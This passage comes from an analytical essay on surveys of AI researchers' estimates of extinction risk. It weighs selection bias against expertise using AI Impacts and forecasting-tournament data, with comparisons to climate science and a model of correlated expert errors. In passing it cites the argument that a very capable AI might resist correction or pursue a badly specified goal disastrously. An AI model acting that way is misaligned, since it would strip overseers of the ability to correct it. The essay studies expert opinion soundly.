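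Events can also change the whole field's views at once. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and only 35% chose a slower one. The questions are too different to compare directly, but if opinion did move that far in three years, recent events must have mattered more than gradual gains in experience.

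Estimates could also fall with experience because worried researchers leave machine learning, perhaps for policy work, and stop publishing at these conferences. This probably isn't the main explanation, since many researchers who turn to AI safety keep publishing there.

It is also possible that technical knowledge raises estimates only at the start. Everyone in the survey had recently published at a leading venue, so the sample included nobody without experience. If a year of training neural networks teaches people everything about them that bears on catastrophe, estimates would rise in a single jump, as cancer risk does with exposure to the drug DES, and would not rise further with experience among published researchers.

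Testing this would require people from outside the field. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a rough comparison because it included specialists in nuclear and biological risks. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 4%), against 3% (about 0.5% to 10%) for the AI experts. Expertise in AI, rather than in another dangerous technology, therefore made no statistically detectable difference, though the groups were small and many of the AI experts had ties to effective altruism.

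The seniority figures therefore count against one version of the expertise explanation, in which people worry because of what they learn by building AI systems. They don't count against the version in which people worry because of what they learn by studying catastrophic risk, since most respondents have never studied it. The figures also give little support to the view that the people who know the technology best dismiss the danger. More than half of researchers with at least 10,000 citations, and nearly half of researchers with twenty years in the field, gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

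### Who answered, and who refused

All these figures describe the 15% who responded. To compare them with the rest, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Women were also under-represented and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of each group.

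Imbalances like these distort the results only if the missing people would have answered differently. There is little sign of that in the survey for industry researchers, whose median was the same as that of academics, or for highly cited authors, who gave much the same answers as everyone else.

A harder problem is that people may have skipped the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later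 regretted it because the questions asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her to ask for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people who are keen to give their opinions. The citation figures support her suspicion about junior people.

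AI Impacts replies that few people could have decided whether to take part based on their views about extinction, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". To attract people with no particular interest in the subject, the team offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes and sent at least four reminders. Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners could make up only a small share of the sample. The median estimate was still 5% among those who had barely thought about the subject.

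The participation numbers mostly support this reply. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, only 3,270 opened the survey, and 492 of them left without answering anything. The roughly 15,000 others never opened it, so they can't have been reacting to the questions unless they knew them from somewhere else. Even if all 492 left because they thought the risk negligible, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%.

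Some people did know the survey from elsewhere. The invitation named the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, and Dietterich complained that the questions had the same slant "as in previous years". Based on a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts mentions that about a tenth of non-respondents might have refused because of their opinions, though it doubts the number is that high. If a tenth did refuse for that reason and would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents think as the respondents do, the share of the whole population answering 5% or more would be about 53%.

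The result is more sensitive to a general tendency for worried people to respond. If researchers who would give at least 5% were one and a half times as likely to take part as the rest, their true share of the field would be 48%. The team's comparison of citations and employers can't detect this, because researchers with the same citations and kind of job may still disagree about extinction. The vague invitation makes a tendency of that size less likely, but nobody has measured the tendency.

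If worried researchers were more likely to respond, that would distort the comparison by seniority only if the tendency was stronger at some career stages than at others. It may have been stronger among senior people, who are more likely to recognise the survey and have less use for $50. If worried veterans were one and a half times as likely to respond as unworried ones, while newcomers responded regardless of their views, the true figure for researchers with twenty years in the field would be about 38% instead of 48%. Concern would then fall more steeply with seniority than the survey shows. Bias could hide a rise only if worried veterans were less likely to respond than unworried ones.

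### The gradient among climate scientists

Climate science offers a clear example of agreement rising with expertise. Doran and Zimmerman (2009), in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, asked earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing average global temperatures. Of the 3,146 who responded, 82% said yes. The figure was 47% among economic geologists (who study mineral and fuel deposits), 64% among meteorologists, and 97% (75 of 77) among climate specialists who had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change.

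Ten years later the pattern was still there, although overall agreement had risen. *Consensus revisited* (Myers et al., 2021) found that 91% of earth scientists thought the warming was mostly due to human activity. Among those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019, the figure was 100%.

In *Consensus on consensus*, Cook and colleagues (2016) compared the available studies and found agreement of 90% to 100% among publishing climate scientists, with higher agreement among people with more expertise. They were responding to the economist Richard Tol, whose figures were lower. They objected that Tol had included surveys of non-experts, such as economic geologists, and of a self-selected group that rejected the consensus.

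A sceptic can raise the same objection about climate scientists as about AI risk specialists. If journals reject papers that doubt human-caused warming, and departments don't hire the people who write them, few doubters will build up a long publication record. Agreement would then rise with publication record because of gatekeeping, a selection effect in which the people already in a field decide who may join them.

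In Doran and Zimmerman's survey, scientists who accepted human-caused warming outnumbered the others by between four and five to one overall, but by more than 37 to one among the specialists. If selection explained the whole difference and nobody ever changed their mind, someone who accepted human-caused warming would have to be about eight times as likely to become a publishing specialist as someone who didn't. That is a large effect, and the number is very uncertain because only two specialists dissented, but the survey can't rule out selection that strong.

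The better reply is that the case for human-caused warming doesn't depend on counting specialists. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed. Greenhouse gases should cause that pattern, a brighter sun should not, and journal editors have no way to produce it. People from outside the field have also checked the evidence. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature records and formed a team to reanalyse them, partly with money from a foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist who has funded opponents of climate policy. In 2012 Muller announced that he had changed his mind and that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. One person changing his mind proves little, but gatekeeping can't explain it, because Muller didn't need the field's approval to reach his conclusion.

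Physical evidence, rather than the shape of the climate gradient, gives us good reason to read that gradient as an expertise effect. AI catastrophe has no equivalent of the temperature record. Climate scientists were also asked about the cause of something that had already happened, and evidence on such a question can bring nearly everyone to the same answer. Informed people have much more room to disagree about the probability of an unprecedented future event, so a weaker gradient among AI researchers would not be surprising even if they were learning a great deal.

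The two fields also measured experience differently. The climate studies counted papers on climate change itself, whereas the AI Impacts table uses citations for any kind of research and years in any part of AI. Many of the economic geologists who doubted human-caused warming must have had long careers and plenty of citations, so a table that ranked earth scientists by seniority alone could have missed the gradient. The closest equivalent in AI to a climate publication record would be a record of work on catastrophic risk from AI, which few of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey are likely to have.

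## Whether estimates rise with attention to the risk itself

A student who has spent most of a year on whether AI might destroy humanity can have given the question far more thought than a researcher with twenty years in machine learning. If people's estimates depend on what they know about the risk, time spent thinking about or studying it should affect those estimates more than career length does.

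### A dose that people choose for themselves

Attention to the risk is a better measure of the relevant expertise than seniority is, because the case for expecting a catastrophe rests on questions that most technical work never raises, such as whether a very capable system would resist correction and whether anyone would notice in time. Someone can build excellent image classifiers without having an opinion on either question. If estimates did not rise with attention, that would count against the expertise explanation more than the flat result for seniority does, because it would mean that studying the arguments changes nobody's estimate, or raises about as many estimates as it lowers.

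Attention to the risk is also far more open to selection than experience is. Experience takes years to gain, but how much people read about extinction can quickly come to depend on whether they already worry about it or find the idea silly. Similarly, people who find a lump read about cancer because they are frightened. In a survey, the people who had read the most about cancer would be the most afraid of having it, even if the reading had calmed some of them.

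Selection also affects who keeps studying the risk. Suppose a researcher spent a weekend on the arguments, found what she thought was a fatal flaw and returned to her own work. Five years later, she may say in a survey that she has given the subject "a little" thought. Her low estimate would then look like the opinion of someone who had hardly considered the arguments.

### The 2023 result

The AI Impacts survey asked all respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues report that those who had thought about these impacts "a lot" or "a great deal" (the high-attention group) gave a median of 9% on the direct question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% among those who had thought about these impacts little or very little (the low-attention group).

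The median was twice as high for the wording about losing control of AI as for the general wording, but the share of people giving at least 10% was only four points higher, at 51% instead of 47%. Medians can jump like this when most people answer in round numbers. Grace (2022), the survey's lead author, noticed the same thing in the previous round, where the median was "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%".

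Few people would answer exactly 9%, so a median of 9% suggests that the high-attention group split almost evenly between answers of 5% or below and answers of 10% or above. No more than about half of the group can have answered 10% or higher. The paper doesn't specify which wording the 9% comes from. If it was the general one, the high-attention group was at most a few percentage points more likely than respondents as a whole to answer 10% or higher.

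On the other main question, which asked people to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the medians for extremely bad outcomes were the same.

| Long-run outcome | Median, high attention | Median, low attention |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 12% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

The high-attention group gave more probability to extremely good outcomes, which fits poorly with the idea that people think about the risk mainly because they are frightened. Frightened people should give such outcomes less probability than others do, or at least no more. A different kind of selection would fit better, in which people who expect AI to transform the world, for better or worse, find it more worth thinking about. Learning could produce the same pattern if people who study the subject come to expect larger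 effects in both directions. But these medians are mostly round numbers, so the differences may be smaller than they look.

Grace and colleagues say that more thought presumably improves predictions, but that "people who think a lot may do so because they are concerned". They don't claim that thinking about AI raised anyone's estimate. Their assumption that more thought improves predictions is less certain than it sounds.

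Thinking about a risk improves predictions when it brings in new information or exposes mistakes. Someone who has gone over the same few arguments for years, with no way to check them, may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Two tables that cannot both be right

One table in the paper's appendix shows a much larger difference, with 71% of the high-attention group giving extremely bad outcomes a probability greater than 10%, compared with 34% of the low-attention group. If these figures were correct, attention would be one of the strongest predictors of concern in the survey.

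The 71% figure and the table of medians can't both be right. If 71% of a group gives estimates above 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, but the table lists it as 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict.

| Group and outcome | Share giving more than 10%, as printed | Median in the other table | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High attention, extremely bad | 71% | 5% | No |
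| Low attention, extremely bad | 34% | 5% | Yes |
| High attention, extremely good | 41% | 15% | No |
| Low attention, extremely good | 68% | 10% | No |

The overall results show that the printed shares of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance are wrong. The high-attention group had 1,113 members and the low-attention group had 621, so those shares imply about 790 and 211 such answers, or roughly 1,000 in total. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, about 1,030 people, gave at least 10%. That leaves fewer than 30 answers of 10% or more to cover both the other 970 respondents and everyone in the two groups who answered exactly 10%, which is a popular answer. The other 970 would have to be far less worried than either group.

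An accidental swap of the two figures for the high-attention group would explain all this. In that case, 41% of the group gave the higher answers for extremely bad outcomes and 71% did so for extremely good ones. The table's "greater than 10%" would also have to mean "at least 10%", which is plausible because the paper uses the two phrases interchangeably elsewhere. In the text, between 41% and 51% of respondents give extinction "a greater than 10% chance", while in the matching chart the same people give it 10% or higher.

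With those two changes, every share is compatible with its median, and the totals are consistent too. About 456 people in the high-attention group and 211 in the low-attention group would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, leaving about 360 of the other 970 respondents who did the same. That is 37%, which is between the low-attention group's 34% and the high-attention group's 41%. Swapping the sizes of the two groups instead would not solve the problem, since 71% would still be incompatible with a median of 5%.

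This is a reconstruction that a recount of the public data could confirm or refute. The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same figures as the 2025 journal article, so the conflict was there from the start. Until someone recounts the answers, the medians are safer to use for both the five-outcome question and the direct one, and the 71% is too doubtful to use.

The conflict also affects an argument in the paper's discussion. In research connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when they saw the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues thought their own respondents' estimates were less likely to drop so far, partly because the table of shares seemed to show higher estimates from people who had thought more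 about AI risk and so had more practice with small probabilities. If the true figures are 41% and 34%, practice still doesn't seem to lower estimates, but the evidence that it raises them is much weaker.

### How much selection the gap would need

The two versions of the table have very different implications for selection. If the printed figures are correct, there were about 3.7 high-attention respondents for every low-attention one among people who gave extremely bad outcomes the higher probabilities, and 0.8 among everyone else. If nobody had learned anything from thinking about the subject, selection alone would have to make the ratio of high to low attention nearly five times as large among worried people as among the rest.

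With the reconstructed figures, the ratios are about 2.2 and 1.6, so selection would only have to favour worried people by a factor of about 1.35. This is much smaller than the factor of about eight needed to explain the agreement among climate specialists through selection alone.

Learning could explain the smaller gap just as easily. Thinking hard about AI would only have to lead seven in every hundred people who did so to raise their estimates from 5% to 10%. Allowing for chance, the true gap in the reconstructed figures could plausibly be from about 2 to 12 points. A small rise like this therefore does little to distinguish expertise from selection.

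The result is more informative about some stronger claims. If careful thought about AI convinced nearly everyone that catastrophe was likely, the high-attention group's median should have been much higher than 5% or 9%. Careful thought doesn't appear to remove the worry either, since the group's members were no less worried than their colleagues. More than half of the respondents to a separate question attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have had the public in mind. But if misunderstanding were also the main source of concern among researchers, those who had thought most about the subject should probably have been less worried than the others.

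Both conclusions depend on what "a lot" of thought means. About 40% of respondents were in the high-attention group, but only about a tenth of all respondents said "a great deal", so they can make up only about a quarter of that group. Many of the rest may have thought about the subject mainly in casual conversation. The question was also about social impacts in general, so a researcher who had spent years on unemployment or biased hiring software could say "a great deal" without having studied extinction. Mixing these people with specialists in catastrophic risk could hide a steep rise in risk estimates among the specialists.

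The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included a small group that had paid much more attention to extinction risk. Grace and colleagues cite its results for 15 general experts on existential risk, whose median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 4.75%, compared with 3% for the AI experts and 2% for the specialists in nuclear and biological risks. This order is consistent with estimates rising with attention to extinction risk, but the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for the existential-risk experts ran from 1.9% to 14%, which overlaps with the intervals for both other groups. The existential-risk experts had also chosen to make a career of studying how humanity might end, so selection is at least as good an explanation for their higher figure as anything they learned.

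### Familiarity and priority in 2019

An earlier survey measured attention differently, by asking researchers how familiar they were with AI safety research, and found no clear relationship between their familiarity and how much priority they thought the research should have. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In autumn 2019, 284 of them rated their familiarity with AI safety research from 0 (had never heard of it) to 4 (knew it very well, for instance because they had worked on it). They then rated how much priority it should have compared with the present, from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more").

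Greater familiarity predicted a slightly higher priority, by 0.100 points (standard error 0.086). The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.27, so the result is consistent with no relationship.

It can't rule out a meaningful relationship either. If the estimate is the change per step of familiarity, support for prioritizing safety research would be 0.4 points higher at the top of the familiarity scale than at the bottom, and the difference could plausibly be as large as one point. Familiarity also had little room to raise support, because 68% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research and 30% had chosen the highest answer. Only eight people said they weren't familiar with it at all.

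Even a strong relationship would have revealed little about risk estimates, because Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly. Their examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and making systems cope with unusual inputs. Someone could know that work well and want much more of it in order to stop image classifiers from mistaking one road sign for another.

Priority also depends on how much is already being done and whether more would help. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% might still want more safety research, since a 0.1% chance of eight billion deaths means eight million expected deaths. Another who puts it at 20% might think the research hopeless and prefer a ban on the most powerful systems.

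In surveys, risk estimates have not risen along with support for safety research. In the AI Impacts survey, the share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, but the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was the same in both years. The researchers surveyed in 2019 supported safety research about as much as those in 2023, yet they gave those outcomes a lower median probability.

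In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system might pursue a badly specified goal with disastrous results. Although 54% said the argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, only 31% thought that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

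In the 2019 survey, familiarity with AI safety did predict support for one policy, having institutions discuss the ethics of potentially harmful research before publishing it. People who knew the field therefore had some concern about risk. But they could have supported such discussions because of deepfakes or surveillance rather than extinction, so this result has the same weakness as the one about priority.

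### Better measures of attention

It is easy to ask people how much they have thought about AI risk, but they don't all use the same scale. A researcher whose office neighbour works full-time on AI risk may describe a hundred hours of reading as "a little", while one whose colleagues never mention the subject may call ten hours "a lot". Such errors usually make the relationship between attention and estimates look weaker than it is. Suppose that 50% of the people who have really studied AI risk put it at 10% or more, compared with 30% of an equally large group who haven't, and that a quarter of each group puts itself in the wrong category. The survey would find 45% and 35%, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

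Errors in recall can also make risk estimates seem to rise more steeply with attention than they do. Frightening thoughts are easier to remember than dull ones, so worried people may overestimate how much time they have spent thinking about the risk.

A survey could reduce the first problem by asking how many hours people had spent in the past year reading about ways AI could cause human extinction, or how many books and papers on the subject they had finished. Their answers would still depend on memory, but ten hours would mean the same thing to everyone. Hours are a poor measure of learning, though, because a person can spend hundreds of them scrolling through arguments online and learn very little.

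The expertise explanation is about knowledge, which a test would measure more directly than self-reports. Asking about particular ideas, as Field did, is more precise than asking about thought in general, but people can claim to know an idea they have only heard of. Researchers could include some invented concepts in the test to catch this. They could also ask people to write the best case for the side they reject, then check whether supporters of that side can tell it from one of their own. The questions would have to draw on critics of AI risk as well as the safety community's favourite texts, because otherwise the test would partly measure how long someone had spent in that community.

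People's publications on catastrophic risk from AI could be used to measure their attention to it without relying on their memory or honesty. But people who study the risk and conclude that there is nothing in it will rarely publish that conclusion, so this measure would leave out many of the best-informed sceptics. Gatekeeping could also distort it, as in climate science.

All three measures would show more accurately how much people had studied the risk, but not why. To separate learning from selection, someone else has to decide who studies it, which sometimes happens by chance. A civil servant may move to an AI policy post because it was the next vacancy, or a lecturer may take over a colleague's course on AI risk. Their estimates before and after would be more informative than those of people who had applied for such work, provided they had little choice.

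An experiment could test whether studying the risk raises people's estimates of it. Researchers could recruit several hundred machine-learning authors, pay them all for ten hours of study, and randomly assign each person to read about either catastrophic risk from AI or an unrelated subject. They would need to follow up everyone they assigned, including those who gave up halfway, because people who found the arguments unconvincing might be the first to quit. A difference between the groups would then be an effect of the reading, though it might reflect how persuasive the writers were more than how strong the evidence was. To see how much the result depended on who chose the texts, researchers could give some participants a reading list compiled by a worried specialist and others a list compiled by a well-informed sceptic.

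## Whether independently trained experts agree

Without an experiment, a good way to tell learning from influence is to compare people who learned about a subject separately. Two experts have independent training if they had different teachers, texts and colleagues, so that neither could have copied a conclusion from the other or from a shared source. If such experts agree, influence can't easily explain it, and it becomes more likely that they agree because of the evidence.

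Experts' independence is a matter of degree, because people who have never met can still learn from the same sources. If most safety researchers first read the argument for catastrophe in the same few books and online essays, a mistake in those would have reached most of them. Similarly, two historians may separately conclude from the same chronicle that a battle took place in March. Their agreement shows that the chronicle is clear, but the chronicler could still have got the month wrong.

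### How many opinions a group is worth

There is a simple formula for how much agreement loses when people share their mistakes. Call an expert's error the gap between their estimate and the one that a perfect reasoner would give on the evidence available. Suppose that n experts all have errors with the same variance, σ², and that r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The errors added together have a variance of nσ² from the individuals, plus n(n − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the error in their average:

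σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent opinions would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 30 experts have errors with an average correlation (r) of 0.5, the formula gives 30/15.5, so they are equivalent to about two independent experts (m). Asking more people of the same kind hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is two here.

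| Average correlation between errors | 30 experts count as | 300 experts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 | None |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding experts from a different community helps much more than adding experts from the same one. Fifteen experts from one community whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.9 independent opinions, and adding another fifteen from that community leaves the total at 1.9. If the extra fifteen come from a second community, and their errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with those of the first, the total rises to 3.2.

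Here r is the correlation between people's errors, not between their estimates. If thirty people all answer 5%, they may each have worked it out correctly or all have made the same mistake, and their answers would be the same either way. On questions that resolve, researchers can measure r by comparing many forecasts with what happened, but for human extinction they have to guess it. If the errors of the more sceptical superforecasters also have a correlation of 0.5, the 88 who answered the tournament's question about AI extinction count as about two independent opinions as well.

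### Whether people who rely on others add evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief that depends on another person's belief adds any evidence. Adam Elga holds that a further opinion should move you only to the extent that you count it as independent of the opinions you have already considered. On this view, if a safety researcher took her estimate from her supervisor, it adds no evidence beyond his, just as a thousand followers add no support to the guru's view in Goldman's example.

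Coady objects that followers may have chosen carefully whom to follow. A retired nurse who needs knee surgery can't check everything her surgeon tells her, but she may have asked former colleagues about several surgeons before choosing him. Her trust is then some evidence that he is good, even though she now believes whatever he says about her knee.

Jennifer Lackey argues that people can depend on a source without giving up their own judgement. Someone who hears a claim from a colleague can compare it with what else they know, watch for signs that the colleague is unreliable, and take responsibility for believing it. They would not have reached the belief alone, but they would have rejected it if something had looked wrong. Lackey thinks this kind of agreement counts, so the number of people who agree can matter even when they share a source.

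The strongest reply is that these are cases of partial independence. The nurse and the critical listener both meet Goldman's condition, because they would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. The more reliably their checks would have caught a mistake, the more weight their agreement adds. If a listener would accept 90% of her colleague's sound claims and 60% of his unsound ones, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 60%. Ten listeners who each checked in a different way would raise it to 98%, while ten who all made the same check would leave it close to 60%.

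On this reply, Lackey is right on her main point, that a shared source doesn't make agreement worthless, but Elga's rule still holds. Nearly all AI risk specialists heard the arguments from somebody else, as people do in any field, so an outsider needs to know how often they would have rejected a bad argument from the same person. The same question applies to a machine-learning professor who dismisses the risk because the rest of the department does.

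### The tournament's experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a rough test, because people who had studied different dangers answered the same question about AI. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and 15 in existential risk generally, while the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or the climate.

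The organisers recruited the superforecasters, who had earned that title in earlier forecasting tournaments, through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. To find experts, they wrote to university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. One advertisement, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for people who had studied existential risk and could spare at least three hours a week for three or four months, and offered $2,000 to $10,000. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Of the experts the organisers chose, 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

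Participants started alone and later worked in teams, where they discussed their forecasts and wrote up the best arguments for and against them. Forecasts about distant years such as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Hadshar explains that participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and that those who best predicted the others' answers got a higher score. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

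The final answers are not strictly independent, because they came after months of discussion. But the organisers report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views, so the final figures probably reflect opinions the participants already held.

Grace and colleagues list the median probability that each group gave to human extinction from AI by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals.

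| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The intervals indicate how much each median might have changed if the organisers had recruited different people of the same kind. The superforecasters' interval overlaps slightly with the AI experts' but lies entirely below those of the other two groups. The clearest contrast in the tournament is therefore between superforecasters and people who specialise in catastrophes other than AI, or in catastrophes generally.

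### Why experts in other dangers come close

If people had to study AI to see the danger, nuclear and biological experts should have answered more like the superforecasters. Perhaps they didn't because the main arguments don't require much knowledge of AI, and anyone used to thinking about disasters can appreciate them. The agreement would then fit the expertise explanation, which predicts that people from separate fields will reach similar conclusions because the arguments are good.

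The nuclear and biological experts had no career interest in AI risk, yet they put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. That is higher than the figures specialists gave for their own subjects, which were 0.55% for nuclear weapons and 1.01% for pathogens. This is evidence against the simple theory that all experts exaggerate the danger they work on.

But the organisers recruited all the experts in much the same way. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the Forecasting Research Institute, warns that the biological experts were unlikely to be representative of their field. Several of the recruitment channels were linked to effective altruism or to work on existential risk. The organisers told a reader that they would expect their biological experts to be more worried about catastrophe than, for example, people at the Global Health Security Conference. More than half of the 14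 biological experts were graduate students. A biologist who spends time on the Effective Altruism Forum may well have read the same essays about AI as the AI experts, so their different degrees don't make their opinions on AI independent.

Another possibility is that some people give high probabilities to disasters of every kind. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' risk estimates were highly correlated across topics, so those more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pathogens and nuclear weapons. Specialists gave higher figures than superforecasters in all three areas.

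| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that danger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |

The ratio of 84 for pathogens is very uncertain because it is based on only seven specialists. Even without it, specialists and superforecasters disagreed about as much on nuclear weapons as on AI in relative terms, though the gap in percentage points was largest for AI. Their disagreement seems to have a lot to do with catastrophes in general, and perhaps only a little to do with AI.

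Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, asked Ezra Karger why people disagree so much about AI risk. One of Karger's hypotheses was that people's risk estimates are correlated across topics because people hold different beliefs about how fragile the world is, or about how well regulators respond to new threats. Such beliefs could come from learning. Someone who has read about the near misses of the Cold War has a reason to think that institutions handle rare dangers badly, and may apply that lesson to AI. The beliefs could just as well come from temperament, with people who find the world fragile choosing to work on one disaster or another. Comparing participants within the superforecaster group would help to distinguish these explanations. Most superforecasters don't study catastrophes for a living, so if their estimates were just as correlated, specialist knowledge could not be the main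 reason.

A general habit of this kind makes agreement among independently trained experts weaker evidence. Suppose half of the variance in experts' errors comes from a shared sense that the world is fragile. Their errors would then have a correlation of 0.5 even if they had never read the same book, and 30 of them would provide only about as much evidence as two independent experts.

Dividing one estimate by another removes some of the effect of a habit of estimating high or low, since a person who doubles every risk leaves the ratios unchanged. The specialists' estimate for AI is about 5.5 times their estimate for nuclear weapons, and the superforecasters' is about 5.1 times, so the two groups nearly agree on that comparison. They disagree on how AI compares with pathogens, since superforecasters put extinction from AI at about 32 times the probability of extinction from pathogens, and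 specialists put it at about three times.

### The spread inside each group

Individual estimates differ enormously, which the medians don't show. In the tournament's public data, the highest superforecaster estimate for AI extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding any answers of exactly zero. Among the AI experts, two gave answers far from everyone else's. The others ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty and did not cluster around the 3% median.

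The experts disagreed even more about nearer dates. Their highest estimate for extinction by 2030 was roughly ten billion times the lowest. Part of this spread may come from a lack of practice with such small probabilities, since few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

The 15 general existential-risk experts agreed more closely. Their estimates for 2100 varied by one or two orders of magnitude, with hardly any outliers. This could mean that people who study the subject most reach similar conclusions, or that they belong to a smaller community and have read the same things.

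We can't use the spread to decide between these, because it reflects only the part of people's errors that they don't share. In the formula, the variance within a group is (1 − r)σ². The shared error, which has variance rσ², shifts every estimate in the group equally, so comparing those estimates can't reveal it. The wide spread among AI experts does show that they haven't all copied a single number. If they have absorbed a common view from their colleagues, that view is compatible with answers of both 0.1% and 90%.

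The disagreement also limits how much expertise can explain. If knowing about AI were enough to determine a person's risk estimate, AI experts would agree much more than they do. Either the evidence is compatible with a wide range of estimates, or the experts know very different things.

People can easily overestimate how much others agree with them. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. Someone who mostly hears from worried colleagues would make this mistake, but so would someone who assumes that other people think as they do.

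### Agreeing that a risk is not negligible

Experts can agree that a risk is too large to ignore and still disagree about its size by a factor of a hundred. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% and a person who puts it at 50% can both sign a statement calling for more research. But the first might reasonably want AI development to continue with better safeguards, while the second would probably want to stop it.

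Grace and colleagues found that their respondents gave similar answers across several questions, several years and different regions. They make only the weaker claim, that this is robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. That seems right as a description of what researchers think, but it would be a mistake to read the median of 5% as a measurement on which they had converged.

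The tournament shows both the weaker kind of agreement and its limits. Hadshar reports that participants divided a hypothetical extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates differed eightfold. That difference mattered more when they divided $50 billion, assuming nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of that money to nuclear risk.

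Some of the disagreement about the size of the risk is about timing and what AI will be able to do. In the same survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% and the AI experts' was 2%, a ninefold gap. Participants also estimated the probability of human extinction by 2200 assuming that transformative AI, which the organisers defined as AI that pushes the world's annual output at least 15% above its previous record, arrives by 2070. The medians were then 3% for superforecasters and 5% for experts. Only 23 experts answered, and their median was 7% when the assumption was instead that AI could cheaply replace human labour. Even so, the two groups may be much closer on what happens if transformative AI arrives than their estimates for this century suggest.

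Even agreement that the risk is not negligible may partly result from the questionnaire's wording. Anyone asked for a percentage is likely to round to 1% or 5%, regardless of who taught them about AI. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader wondered whether AI experts, like the college graduates in the related research, would give far lower figures, perhaps one in 50,000, if asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that most of the experts already had considered views, so the wording probably affected them less. If it did affect them, even independently trained experts would share the resulting error.

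### Researchers who studied in Asia

The AI Impacts survey also lets us compare AI researchers by where they took their first degrees. The safety community is based mainly in the United States and Britain. If contact with it were the main reason that AI researchers worry about extinction, those who studied in Asia should on average worry less, because fewer of them would have encountered its members or arguments as students.

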